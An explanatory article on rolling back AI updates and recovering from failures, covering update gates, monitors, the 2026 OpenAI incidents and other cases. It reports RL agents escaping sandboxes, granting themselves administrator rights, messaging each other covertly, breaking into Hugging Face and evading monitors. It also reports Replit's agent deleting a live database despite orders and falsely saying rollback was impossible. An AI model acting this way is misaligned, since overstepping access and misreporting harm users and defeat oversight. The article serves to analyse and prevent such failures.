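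Rollback after activation failed about one time in five. An update can make rollback harder by removing functions that a rollback or safe stop depends on, as some of the faulty versions did. The sequence therefore includes a recovery check before activation, which tests whether the old version will still load, whether the fallback still works and whether the monitor can still detect the usual signs of failure.

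*Pioneer Agent*, whose system reverted a failed fix instead of adding another, also applies a gate to small fine-tunes. On a separate test set, a retrained model may miss at most two questions that its predecessor answered correctly. Because this limit is a fixed number, the gate is stricter on larger tests, allowing errors on 2% of 100 questions but 0.2% of 1,000. The agent also mixes in some of the model's earlier training data, usually 10–20% of the total, to preserve what the model learned before. It improved or preserved performance in all seven test scenarios, whereas simple retraining on the logged data lost up to 43 percentage points.

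### Detecting a fault without recovering from it

Rollback works only if the fault is in the part it restores. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested a monitor on an agent that gathers evidence for a question over 30 steps. From the fifth step on, the experiment sent the search tool a query from a different question, so the agent received genuine passages about the wrong subject.

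The monitor is loosely based on the Kalman filter, a method of tracking objects that compares each sensor reading with a prediction. It represents the evidence the agent expects and the passage it receives as lists of numbers, and computes their mismatch:

ν = 1 − cos(expected, received)

The mismatch is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The monitor squares it, scales it by its normal variation and averages the result over the last three steps. It raises an alarm when this average exceeds the 95th percentile from normal runs. The agent counts as recovered when the average falls to 85% of the alarm level.

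After an alarm, a controller could change how the agent obtained its evidence, reduce how much new evidence affected the agent's internal state, or roll that state back towards an earlier one. These responses were switched off one at a time.

| Controller | Runs in which the alarm sounded | Share of those that recovered | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three responses | 79% | 3% | 4.0 steps |
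| No rollback | 100% | 11% | 9.6 steps |
| No reduction in influence | 100% | 19% | 4.0 steps |
| No change to how evidence is obtained | 78% | 0% | – |

A monitor can detect a fault from an abnormal signal alone, but recovery requires removing the cause, which here was the misdirected search. Restoring the agent's earlier state didn't repair the search tool, so the next passage was wrong again. No run recovered without the response that changed how the agent obtained evidence.

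More surprisingly, recovery was more common without rollback. The numbers are small, since 3% of the detected cases is about three runs out of 120, compared with about 13 without rollback. In his discussion, Or states that rollback made recovery more frequent, which contradicts his results.

The way Or measured recovery may explain the pattern. Suppose the question is about a river and the tool returns passages about a singer. If rollback keeps the agent's state close to the river, the mismatch between the passages and what the agent expects stays high, and the agent never counts as recovered. Without rollback, its state can move towards the singer until the mismatch falls, and the agent then counts as recovered even though its state has moved away from the question. He saw this happen in agents with no controller, whose mismatch fell while their state moved far from the original question.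 Some of the extra recoveries without rollback may have happened this way, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent did its job better without it.

### A hundred accepted updates

Even a good gate lets some harmful updates through, and an agent that updates often will eventually adopt one. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 updates, of which 200 are harmful. The gate catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones:

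Harmful updates accepted: 200 × 0.10 = 20

Good updates accepted: 800 × 0.95 = 760

Harmful share of accepted updates: 20 / 780 ≈ 2.6%

If the risks are independent, the chance that 100 accepted updates include at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − 0.026)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 93%.

At Composer's pace of one cycle every five hours, 100 updates would take about three weeks. A gate that caught 99% of harmful updates would reduce the chance to 23%, which is still high if one bad update can do serious damage.

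Adding rollback gives limited protection. If a monitor later reversed three-quarters of the harmful updates that passed the 90% gate, the chance that at least one stayed in place after 100 acceptances would fall from 93% to 47%, and the reversed updates would still do harm until the monitor reacted. This assumes that the monitor can detect what the gate missed. In the robot experiment, the gate allowed the reward to fall by up to 10%, and the rollback detector allowed the same reward to fall by up to 15%. An update that reduced the reward by 8% would therefore have passed the gate without triggering a rollback. A monitor adds more protection if it measures something that the gate didn't, or if real use differs from the test.

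### Correcting for an optimistic evaluator

Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, limits the chance that an agent ever wrongly accepts an update, for example to 5%. Like Dejavu, it gives each successive test a smaller share of the error budget. The developers freeze the proposed version and test it on tasks that played no part in its design. If the agent sees the results and revises its proposal, the revised version must be tested on new tasks.

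The framework also allows for an evaluator that scores new versions too generously. For each measure it computes

lower bound = g − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − b − √(8 ln(1/c)/m).

Here g is the average gain over n test tasks. The developers also compare their usual evaluator with a more trusted one, such as a panel of people, on m further tasks. The average amount by which the usual evaluator overstates the gain is b. The square roots are margins that allow for sampling error, and e and c are the permitted chances that the respective margins are too small.

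The agent may try out an update only if it meets three conditions:

1. On at least one main goal, the lower bound on the improvement over the current version reaches a minimum worthwhile amount.
2. On every protected ability, the lower bound rules out a loss greater than a set tolerance, compared with a fixed reference version.
3. The update passes all mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools and data the agent may use.

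The update then goes through a limited trial, perhaps on a small share of requests, before it becomes permanent.

The fixed reference prevents the gradual decline that the robot's gate would allow. Developers can replace an outdated reference, but the new one must pass a separate test against the old one, and the tolerances add up. If each update may score 0.05 below the current reference and each of three replacement references may score 0.02 below its predecessor, the agent may score up to 0.11 below the original reference.

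Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten updates each. Each update was equally likely to be good, with a real gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a real loss of 0.10. The minimum worthwhile improvement was 0.05. In the most optimistic setting, the evaluator overstated every gain by 0.25. The table applies the formula to a typical first update, with 5,000 tasks in each sample.

| | Good update | Harmful update |
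|---|---|---|
| Real change | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| Gain reported by the evaluator | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Bound without correction for optimism | 0.46 (accept) | 0.11 (accept) |
| Bound with correction | 0.12 (accept) | −0.23 (reject) |

Without the correction, the gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns should have contained no harmful updates by chance, so the gate failed in practically every campaign where it could. With the correction, it accepted no harmful updates. When the evaluator overstated gains by only 0.10, neither version of the gate made a mistake, because a harmful update then appeared to bring no gain.

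The simulation doesn't establish how common such optimism is in practice, but OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update is a real example.

The corrected gate needs large samples to avoid rejecting good updates. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, it accepted only 53–76% of the good updates, depending on the evaluator's bias, while the uncorrected gate accepted all of them. With 20,000 tasks, the corrected gate also accepted all of them, but these were large improvements. Reliably accepting an update that beats the threshold by 0.10 could take about 85,000 tasks per measure for the first update and 232,000 for the hundredth, according to Lonkar's conservative formula. Four-fifths of those tasks also need a score from the trusted evaluator, which is hardly practical if the evaluator is a panel of people and the agent updates every day.

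The correction also fails if the developers measure the evaluator's optimism on unrepresentative tasks. In another simulation, the measured bias was 0.05 but the real bias was 0.25. The gate accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 tasks in each sample.

### Restoring memories and settings

If an adopted update turns out badly, putting back the old prompt or model may not be enough. Lonkar recommends preparing a recovery package and testing the recovery procedure like any other piece of software. The package can contain:

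- the previous configuration;
- the versions of the tools and interfaces it worked with;
- feature flags, which switch individual functions on and off;
- the routing settings that determine where each request goes;
- information on which memory formats the old version can read, and the steps for converting between them.

An assistant's memory is hard to roll back because some of the changes to it are worth keeping. Suppose an update to the online shop's assistant merges its separate notes on each customer into one summary. The old assistant can read only separate notes. The shop can restore a snapshot of Friday's memory, but then it loses Monday's changes of address. Lonkar's alternative is a reversible migration, a conversion that the shop can run backwards. To do this, the shop would have to keep the original notes alongside the summaries and save new information in a form that the old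 assistant can also read.

A reversible migration would also preserve any bad habits the faulty version had written down. If Monday's assistant noted that vouchers work well, Friday's would read that advice. To avoid this, the shop could label each note with the version that wrote it, then keep the addresses and remove the advice. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest, however, that harmful advice won't always be easy to recognize.

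A rollback can also leave smaller records unrestored. In the robot experiment, each skill kept a history of its rewards to detect whether later training had made it worse. The rollback restored the skill's weights but not this history, so the system could measure the restored skill's progress against the version it had just removed. Qin and colleagues knew about this mismatch and accepted it.

Lonkar wants the candidate to stay unchanged during the limited trial, so that the version in use is still the one that passed the tests. An agent that normally writes a note to its memory after every task would have to stop until the trial ended, or its developers would have to treat each new state of that memory as another candidate.

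## Training runs whose agents reached real systems

Lonkar's gate controls which updates go into use, but an agent in RL training acts before there is an update to test. Developers normally keep the agent in a sandbox. If the sandbox is connected to a real network, the training run can become live without anyone intending it.

In 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs reached real systems. OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models several times that year, and its public statements describe how it noticed the problems, what it stopped and when it resumed.

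### How a sandbox becomes live

In its technical report on an incident that July, OpenAI describes its agents' containers, which were isolated environments with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Some tasks allowed limited browsing. Others were supposed to have no internet access, but many of their containers could still reach a shared internal server that supplied software packages. Each such connection is a possible way out, and agents have many chances to find one when a developer runs millions of attempts.

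RL can also reward agents for looking for ways to get online. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox blocked the internet. It worked on the task for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to get online.

Suppose 16 agents attempt such a task, and one gets the answer by breaking out. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/16, or about 0.06. The agent that broke out scores 0.94 above average, and the 15 that stayed inside score 0.06 below it. Because the task is impossible to solve honestly, training reinforces only the breakout, whereas on a solvable task it would also reinforce honest successes.

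These numbers are illustrative, but OpenAI found real examples. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

In the same review, OpenAI found that agents had been sending each other unauthorized messages. Serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply while the overall rate stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that counted all the messages equally would have shown little change.

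### A long-running model that lost its access

The first pause concerned a model that could work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), earlier models stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it got past its sandbox's restrictions and posted its results on the public site GitHub, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack.

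OpenAI noticed the behaviour because it had allowed only limited, monitored internal use of the model. It paused access but hasn't said how quickly or for how long. During the pause, it turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to check it.

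Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments, but failed.

The replay tested the model against known failures before access was restored. It is hard to judge how strict this test was, because OpenAI gives no counts and the model doesn't behave the same way each time. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards. OpenAI paused access, then restored it with a model that had further training and closer supervision, rather than rolling back to an earlier version.

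### Four warnings before a shutdown

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case. During cybersecurity evaluations, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The evaluations weren't training runs, but the model mainly responsible had been trained with RL in May and June, when agents in training had already found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages.

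The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) list several earlier warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet | In early July, the leaders of the security response still didn't know about the message exchange |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
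| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared package server under heavy agent activity | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and, the next day, blocked them from running at all |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, eight days before the last alert and more than six weeks after the first warning. The three later warnings came from security and system monitoring, not training metrics. A training metric might have looked good, because some of the behaviour behind the incident had earned reward.

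On 5 July, OpenAI repaired the systems around the model but did not change the model itself. Its repairs to the server also cleared the agents' messages. By 8 July, agents running the same research model had regained internet access and set up a new message exchange.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server, so replacing only the model would not have been enough either. Material left on a shared server can influence later agents even if the developer has restored or replaced the weights.

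After 20 July, OpenAI cut the research containers off from the package server and, by 23 July, had shut down all work with the model's family and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. To withdraw a model, a developer has to know where all the copies are, and large training programs produce many.

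OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but they didn't cover these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had refined its monitoring with the incident in mind. Staff received an alert on 27 June but let the evaluation continue, so an earlier alert might not have made them stop it sooner.

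During an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model went beyond the boundary of the test and used real outside accounts and services. OpenAI says the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

### The two-week pause and its conditions

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

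OpenAI said it paused training because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI has since pointed out that it did not halt all research.

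Workloads had to meet new requirements for isolation and network access before they could resume. OpenAI also required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

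An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the monitoring detected a problem. This limit is not especially short, since the long-running model took about an hour to get out of a sandbox.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents' actions takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. The monitoring has to run for as long as the agents do, unlike DeepSeek's temporary protection against loss spikes. OpenAI also mentions great cost and delays to its research, but gives no figure.

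The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI said it would first use smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. It also reports that some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

The same announcement includes a test based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the simulations, whereas Astra never did. This is encouraging for failures like the July incident. But OpenAI presented the test as part of the case for releasing Astra, and it hasn't said what result would have kept the large RL run on hold, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

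### The September incident

About three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in another training run gained limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web for its search task.

Detection was much faster this time. Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's incident report. An automatic stop needs regular testing, and staff need to know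 in advance what to do if it fails.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones but took it seriously because it was the first since the security improvements. Its safety case, the argument that the training was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

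OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". By this account, OpenAI, unlike Cursor, had no faulty reward to correct. But a penalty teaches an agent only after it has done something wrong, so if the sandbox has a way out, the agent may affect real systems before it learns to stay inside.

In its announcements from 20 July to 1 September, OpenAI described paused work, locked weights and further training, but didn't mention returning a model to earlier weights. The press reports on the September pause don't mention it either. OpenAI hasn't said which checkpoint the large run restarted from in August.

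### Eleven days and a restart

Press reports give different dates for the September incident. NDTV gives 2 September, while Business Standard gives the 20th, citing OpenAI's incident report. OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This fits the 20th, since a pause that began on the 2nd would have lasted 29 days. OpenAI seems to count the 11 days from when it stopped the first run. It decided on the wider pause afterwards, so other runs may have been paused for less time.

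OpenAI decided to resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it. It added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked the agent. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

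This test was tougher than replaying old failures because it was also meant to find new ones. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, so a more difficult route could still exist.

Training resumed with internet access blocked. Blocking access addresses the basic problem more directly than changing the reward, because an agent that can't reach real systems can make mistakes without affecting them. This still depends on the block working, and in September OpenAI had believed that its agents were already offline.

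Most of the evidence for the restart comes from OpenAI itself. On 22 October, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

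## When restoring the old version does not restore the situation

OpenAI could lock its models' weights and repair its sandboxes, but neither step undid the break-in at Hugging Face. A rollback can likewise fail to improve the situation, or make it worse, if the system has already acted on the world, its surroundings have changed since the copy was saved, or the disturbance has begun to sustain itself.

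### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without permission. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent still deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

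When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reversed database changes, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

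The agent's explanation that it had panicked is no more trustworthy than its claim about the rollback, because a language model can produce a plausible account of either without checking anything. Someone who believed the rollback claim might have given up on data that was still there. Analytics India Magazine reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised several changes, including making agents consult the company's internal documentation.

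The data survived because the database service had kept a history. Neon, which hosted databases for Replit's users, says it typically kept every change for up to seven days, so Replit could restore a database to any moment in that period. If an error went unnoticed for longer than that, Replit could no longer restore the database to a point before the error.

Restoring an old copy of a database loses the records added since it was made. If an application takes orders for three hours after a deletion, a copy from before the deletion won't include those orders. Neon says there is no safe way to merge two versions of a database that have diverged, so somebody would have to work out which records to carry over.

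Masad also announced that Replit would separate the development database from the live one. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent can now read live data but can't modify it. This protects data better than an improved rollback would, because it prevents the deletion. Publishing a new version can still delete live data, because it applies the agent's structural changes, such as a removed column, to the live database. Replit flags changes that could delete data and applies them only after the user approves.

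### Making actions reversible

One of the three main ways engineers can keep an agent's actions reversible is to take snapshots of everything the agent can change. The security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" function of this kind for files, databases, configurations and code. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026), Rubrik's general manager for AI said that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

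They can also stage an action, which means preparing it but delaying its effect. If the online shop's assistant approves refunds during the day and the shop pays them at six o'clock, the shop loses no money on a mistake found at five. But every customer has to wait, including those whose refunds were correct.

Once the money has gone to the customer, the shop needs a compensating action, such as asking the customer to return it. Compensating actions can fail, since the customer may refuse, and they can cause new problems. If the assistant emails 500 people the wrong delivery date, the shop can send them all a correction, but some people will read only one of the two emails.

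Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, turned the idea of reversible action into a formal rule. STRATUS, built by researchers at IBM and two universities, repairs faults in cloud services without a person in the loop. It uses language models in separate roles: some agents detect and diagnose faults and may only read data, while a mitigation agent carries out repairs. An undo agent reverses failed repairs by a fixed procedure. The rule depends on a measure of how bad the current state s is:

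μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, for example, a service with four alerts, two broken commitments and one unhealthy machine scores 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. Each repair then follows the same steps:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
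3. If the system is still running and μ is no higher than at the start, the repair stays in place.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The rule compares only the start and the end, because many good repairs make things worse for a while. These are three of the paper's examples.

| Repair | Severity at start, midway and end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a failing machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep |
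| Install an upgrade | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep |
| Install a faulty upgrade | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo, back to 15 |

No repair ends at a higher severity than it began with. By induction, the severity between repairs never rises above its level when the fault was first detected. Unlike the robot's gate, which allowed a small loss with each update, this rule allows no losses that could add up.

STRATUS records each action on a stack, along with the state it replaced, and undoes the most recent action first. If an agent patches a program twice, the second record contains the program with the first patch applied, so undoing the second patch last would leave the first patch in place. The method suits modern cloud platforms, where an operator describes how the system should look and the platform works towards that description, because the undo agent only has to restore the old description.

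STRATUS rejects any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is not yet possible for some data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, which may need compensating actions. Their filter could also miss a destructive command. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which an agent can express only seven types of recovery action and a small trusted program checks each one before it runs. This leaves fewer gaps, but the agent can't attempt a repair that needs any other type of action.

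STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two sets of benchmark problems, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to undo, which let the agent try a repair, reverse it and try another. The comparison measures successful repairs, so it is weaker evidence of how precisely undo restored each state. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that the evidence for such practices in agent applications still comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

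The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system. In real use, an unrelated machine may fail during a good repair, and if severity rises, the rule will undo the repair. The proof leaves out lasting harm to customers as well. A reversed repair disappears from the system's recorded history, but reversing it can't restore the orders that customers abandoned while severity stood at 30.

### Knight Capital and the old code

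Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million in August 2012 after a faulty software update, and its attempt to roll back made the fault worse. Its software was an automated trading system that followed fixed rules and did not learn. The case is still useful here because the regulator published an unusually detailed account, SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). (The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission.)

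Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to the exchanges. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for retail orders. Knight wrote code to handle these orders and marked them with a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag therefore had two meanings, depending on which code a server was running.

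| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| New | Routes normally | Uses the new retail function |
| Old | Routes normally | Starts Power Peg, which no longer stops |

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and no second person checked. On 1 August, the day the programme began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening. The emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

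After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading.

While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which would have been a sensible response to a faulty update. The old code had been harmless in July because no orders used the flag. After the rollback, incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers as well.

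Knight Capital's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight couldn't undo those trades by restoring any version of the software. It was left with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, some of them bets on falling prices, and lost about 7% of that sum closing them. Other investors had also traded at prices that Knight's orders had moved. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

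### Outdated checkpoints

A checkpoint of a learning system can become outdated, as Knight's old code did. Suppose the shop changes its refund tool on Monday to read numbers as percentages instead of amounts in pounds. The shop then restores Friday's assistant but not Friday's tool. The assistant requests a £20 refund on a £300 order by sending the number 20, and the customer receives 20%, or £60. The assistant's weights are the same as on Friday, when this request was correct.

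The evaluator can be mismatched with the restored version too. Lonkar points out that an agent's update may change the mechanism that later produces evidence about it, for example by using a different output format from the one an evaluator reads. If the shop adapts its evaluator to Monday's format, the restored assistant may score badly because of its format even if its answers are good, and an automatic monitor could then reject it.

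To undo a slow drift, an operator therefore needs a checkpoint from before the drift began, but the older the checkpoint, the more the tools, data and users may have changed since. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback currently restores the project's files by default but leaves the database alone unless the user selects it, and the live database needs a separate procedure. This protects recent data but can leave old code running against a newer database.

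### Failures that outlast their cause

Removing the original cause of a failure does not always end it. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described a pattern they had seen over years of running large computer systems, in which a short disturbance pushes a service into a bad state and the service stays there after the disturbance ends. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025) explains that a sustaining effect, such as a flood of repeated requests, prevents recovery.

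This example takes its load, capacity and retry limit from the university course slides *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, but uses a different disturbance. A service receives 10,000 new requests a second and can handle 11,000. The customer's program waits one second for an answer before trying again, and makes at most three tries in all. The service handles requests in order of arrival and can't detect which customers have stopped waiting. A network fault stops the service for two seconds.

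| Second | New requests | Repeated requests | Handled | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stopped) | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 (stopped) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 3 (running again) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 49,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 68,000 |

From the third second, the service runs at full speed, but every answer arrives after the customer's program has stopped waiting for it. Each program therefore makes all three tries, for a total of 30,000 requests a second. The queue grows by 19,000 requests a second for as long as customers keep coming.

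Restarting the service with an empty queue doesn't help either, because the customers' programs are still repeating their requests. Another 30,000 arrive in the next second, and 19,000 are still waiting at the end of it, which is already a delay of 1.7 seconds. The restart fully restores the service, but it doesn't stop the repeated requests, which come from outside it.

The operator has to break the loop. If customers' programs stop repeating requests after the fourth second, 10,000 requests arrive and 11,000 leave each second, so the queue shrinks by 1,000 a second and answers arrive in time again after 57 seconds. Limiting the length of the queue also works, because the service then answers the requests it accepts while somebody is still waiting for them. The operator can also leave more spare capacity. With fewer than about 3,670 new requests a second, even three tries each would stay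 below 11,000 and the service would recover by itself, but two-thirds of its capacity would be idle in normal use.

Such failures are rare but severe. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports from organizations of many sizes. According to Huang's (2022) slides on the study, the team found 21 metastable failures in over 600 reports. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and engineers' mistakes triggered about 45% of them. The survey can't show how common these failures are overall, because companies choose which incidents to publish.

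Reverting a faulty update removes a trigger. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues, who regard the feedback loop as the root cause, rather than the trigger, because many different triggers can lead to the same bad state. By that reasoning, a company that only reverts the update remains exposed to other triggers.

A learner that has changed its users can get caught in a similar loop. Suppose the shop's customers used to give tracking links and vouchers the same average rating of four stars. A faulty update then gives everyone vouchers for a week. The shop restores the old assistant, which again sends links half the time, but customers now expect a voucher and give a link only two stars. The overall average falls to three, so a voucher scores one star above average and a link one below. The restored assistant therefore learns to give vouchers, and customers continue to expect them.

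Here the reward formula, the weights and the optimizer memory are the same as before the update, and only the customers have changed. The shop could stop the assistant from learning until customers' expectations fade, or cap the number of vouchers, much as an operator limits a queue. This is an analogy, since Huang's survey covered failures in computer services, not learning systems. The rate at which customers' expectations fade is also harder to calculate than the length of a queue.

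### Testing recovery in advance

An operator can discover many of these problems by rehearsing a rollback before needing one. A useful rehearsal runs the old version with today's tools, data and incoming requests. If Knight had tested its old code with flagged orders, it would have seen Power Peg start. A rehearsal could have shown Lemkin on his first day whether the database was recoverable, without his asking the agent.

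Rehearsing a recovery can also cause losses. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using artificial data. One trading desk was still using those data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and restricted the system involved. The SEC criticized Knight for not examining whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system.

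Gradual release is meant to limit the damage from a bad version by exposing only a few servers or users to it at first. Knight released its code over several days, but the retail programme had not begun, so the release did not test how the code handled flagged orders. A trial has to include the conditions in which the new version will be used. It also needs the right measure, as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update showed. Lonkar adds that a limited trial can't repair an invalid statistical comparison made earlier.

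During a gradual release, old and new versions also run side by side, so they must interpret shared data in the same way. The safest practice is to add new fields and flags without reusing old ones, and to delete the old ones only when nobody will need to return to the old version. Replit warns in its documentation about removing columns that still contain data, changing data types and renaming tables. It lets users test such changes on a temporary copy of the live system. This test shows whether the new version works with the changed database, but users would have to run the old version on the same copy to find out whether a rollback would work.

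The evidence for these practices is mostly retrospective. The SEC concluded that either a second check of the installation or monitoring of the 97 emails could have averted Knight's loss. Both conclusions are convincing because each check addresses a specific step in the failure, but a company can't use them to estimate how many failures monthly rehearsals will prevent. For learning systems, the failed rollbacks in the simulated robot tests are reason enough not to assume that an untested rollback will work.

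### When a safety net encourages risk

Reliable rollback reduces the cost of mistakes, so people may make more of them. Suppose a team makes ten changes a week, one in ten goes wrong, and each failure costs £1,000. Rollback cuts the cost of a failure to £250. If the team responds by making 50 changes a week with the same failure rate, its weekly losses rise from £1,000 to £1,250. Rollback has not made the service safer in this case, though the extra changes may still be worth the added losses.

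Companies promote this boldness as a benefit. Replit's documentation says checkpoints "enable fearless experimentation", and Chen and colleagues say that limiting the damage an agent can do lets it attempt ambitious repairs. Both claims are reasonable where undo works. But users and agents may be just as confident when dealing with a live database, a payment or an email, which the checkpoint doesn't cover. This risk is another reason to follow Lonkar's advice on irreversible actions, for example by letting an agent edit files freely but requiring approval before it sends money.

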